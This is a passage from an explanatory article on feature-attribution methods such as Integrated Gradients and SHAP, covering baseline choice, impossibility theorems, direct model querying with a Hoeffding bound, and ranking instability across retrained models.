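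The first row of the table also shows that replacing IG with a local method does not solve the problem in general. The gradient gives the exact slope at the input, but in a rich class of models that slope may hold only over a negligible distance. A distant baseline can be the better choice. Suppose a function of one feature has slope 1 overall, plus tiny wiggles that never shift the output by more than 0.01. The wiggles can give the gradient at the input any value, but they change the attribution from a baseline at distance 1 by at most 0.02. With several features, a distant baseline protects less against the wiggles, because they can move credit between features without changing the total.

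A baseline inside the neighbourhood the user asks about would avoid the theorem's second assumption, but it would bring back saturation, the problem IG was meant to solve.

### Did IG ever promise this?

A defender of IG can reply that the theorem concerns whether a small further change to the input would raise the output, which IG does not address. For both $g$ and $h$, the output rises by 1 from baseline to input, and the attribution of 1 correctly gives that rise.

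Work on counterfactual explanations, which describe a change that would lead to a different prediction, supports this distinction. *Aumann-SHAP* (2026) notes that these explanations answer a different question from attributions for a single prediction. *On the Connection between Game-Theoretic Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) points out that a single counterfactual identifies which features to modify but does not rank them, while SHAP gives every feature a score. Those scores do not automatically show which change would lead to a different prediction.

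This reply is fair to the mathematics, but it rules out many uses of attributions, because people often use them to draw conclusions about inputs other than the one being explained. Günther and colleagues describe a doctor who reads the contributions of a patient's features as a guide to what would happen if someone acted on those features. Similarly, a rejected applicant who learns that savings had a large negative attribution will probably conclude that saving more would help.

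When features interact, a feature's IG attribution does not necessarily show how the output would change if that feature alone were set to its baseline value. For the earlier function $\min(a, b)$, with input (1, 3) and a baseline of zeros, IG gives $b$ an attribution of 0, yet setting $b$ to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0. A contrast baseline has the same limitation, although it makes clear what the input is being compared with.

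Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, see the question "Which features are important?" as the problem. They regard an attribution as a statistic that summarises a complicated function, as a mean summarises a dataset. A statistic is useful only if people know which question it answers. When different mathematical definitions of an informal idea turn out to be equivalent, as happened with computability, that is evidence that they capture the idea. Attribution methods give very different answers, so they cannot all be capturing the same notion of importance. The same argument applies to one method with two baselines, unless the user can say which question the attribution answers under each baseline.

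There are few direct objections to the theorem. The nearest is in an appendix to *Sum-of-Parts* (2023), and the objection there is that Bilodeau and colleagues need complex functions with many linear pieces and offer only negative results. The paper's own impossibility theorem concerns much simpler functions with one group of correlated features, and it proposes giving attributions to groups instead of single features. But $h$ has only two linear pieces, so the basic problem does not require much complexity, and Bilodeau and colleagues do propose an alternative.

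Mindful Modeler's newsletter article *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?* offers a more general defence, arguing against "explainability perfectionism". It accepts many criticisms of attribution methods as guidance for research, but not as reasons to stop using the methods in practice. Günther and colleagues partly agree. They consider attributions a useful heuristic for exploring data or debugging code, where a wrong hint does little harm, but not a safe basis for legal or medical decisions.

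Others would change the axioms. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) keeps linearity but drops completeness, which it shows to be contradictory without a baseline. For example, no feature affects the output of a constant function, so every attribution should be zero, but completeness would require the attributions to add up to the constant. The paper instead starts from functions that equal 1 inside a region and 0 outside, defines attributions for those, and builds other models as sums of them. The theorem does not apply to the resulting attributions, but that alone does not guarantee that they predict anything.

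### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task first and then running the model on relevant inputs. In the opening example, two extra runs are enough to distinguish $g$ from $h$. At inputs of 0.9 and 1.1, $g$ outputs 0.9 and 1.1, while $h$ outputs 1.1 and 0.9.

For a harder question, the procedure might look like this:

1. State the question precisely, for example how often the applicant's score would rise if income increased by a random amount of up to 10%.
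2. Draw many such increases at random and run the model on each changed application.
3. Report the share of runs in which the score rose.

A standard result in statistics, Hoeffding's inequality, gives the number of runs that is sufficient. To estimate a share to within $\epsilon$, with a probability of at most $\eta$ of missing by more, the user needs

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(2/\eta)}{2\epsilon^2}$$

Keeping the error within five percentage points with 95% confidence takes 738 runs, and halving the error takes four times as many. This guarantee holds for every model, however complex, and the theorem rules out such a guarantee for attributions.

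The drawback of querying the model directly is the amount of computation it takes. For images, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that examining just 10 pixels takes about 20,000 evaluations of the model. At that rate, a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels would need about 100 million, whereas IG usually needs 20 to 300 gradient computations for all the pixels together. Direct querying therefore suits a user who wants to examine a few specific features, and attributions may still help in choosing them.

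The user also has to choose which changes to try, much as they would choose a baseline. A range of 10% may give a different answer from a range of 50%, and raising income alone may produce an applicant unlike any in the data. But a statement such as "the score rose in 70% of these cases" describes exactly what the model did, whereas an attribution must still be interpreted.

### Correlated features and retrained networks

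Caraker and colleagues prove a different impossibility theorem, which concerns rankings across several trained models. They would like a ranking of features to have three properties:

- **Faithful:** if a model gives $a$ a higher attribution than $b$, the ranking puts $a$ above $b$.
- **Stable:** the same ranking applies to every model that the training procedure could produce.
- **Total:** for every pair of features, one ranks above the other, with no ties. Caraker and colleagues call this "complete", but it has nothing to do with IG's completeness.

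When features are strongly correlated, no ranking can be faithful, stable and total. The proof is four lines long, and Caraker and colleagues have checked it by computer in the proof language Lean. The earlier example, in which two features $a$ and $b$ are always equal in the data, shows why. Training might produce a network that computes $2a$ or one that computes $2b$, and both make the same predictions on the data. A total ranking has to put one feature first, say $a$. If the ranking is stable, it also puts $a$ first for the network that computes $2b$. But that network ignores $a$, so a faithful ranking would have to put $b$ first.

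The theorem applies whenever one feature outranks another in one trained model and ranks below it in a different one. Caraker and colleagues argue that this is inevitable if the features are interchangeable in the data and the training procedure favours neither. Each order then has a probability of one half, so two training runs produce different orders half the time. Correlated features that are not interchangeable can keep a stable order, for instance if one is a much noisier copy of the other.

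A survey of 77 public datasets found unstable rankings in 68% of them. One example is a credit model that uses income and debt-to-income ratio, which are strongly correlated in lending data. Over 20 training runs with different random seeds, SHAP can rank each of these features first about half the time. Most of the detailed results concern SHAP and tree-based models, so they do not show how often retraining a neural network changes IG's rankings.

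Their remedy, DASH, trains many models and averages the absolute SHAP values. If two features' attributions differ by $\Delta$ on average, and the difference has a standard deviation of $\sigma$ between models, the recommended number of models is

$$M = \frac{2.71\, \sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

rounded up. If the differences are normally distributed, the average then puts the two features in the wrong order about 5% of the time. A gap half as large as the standard deviation requires 11 models. For interchangeable features the gap is zero, no number of models is enough, and the right report is a tie. Caraker and colleagues state that averaging at least 25 models brings the rate of reversals below 1%.

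DASH gives up totality by allowing ties. Its ranking also describes what networks trained on these data tend to learn, rather than what a particular network does. A tie between $a$ and $b$ is a sensible summary of that tendency, but it would mislead an applicant whom a bank rejected using the network that computes $2a$, because that network never used $b$.

Changing the baseline cannot remove this disagreement. Whatever the baseline, IG gives $b$ an attribution of zero for the network that computes $2a$, and gives $a$ zero for the one that computes $2b$. Averaging over networks does not settle which baseline to use either. If every training run produced the earlier model $3a + 2b$, retraining would not change the ranking, but the ranking would still depend on the baseline.
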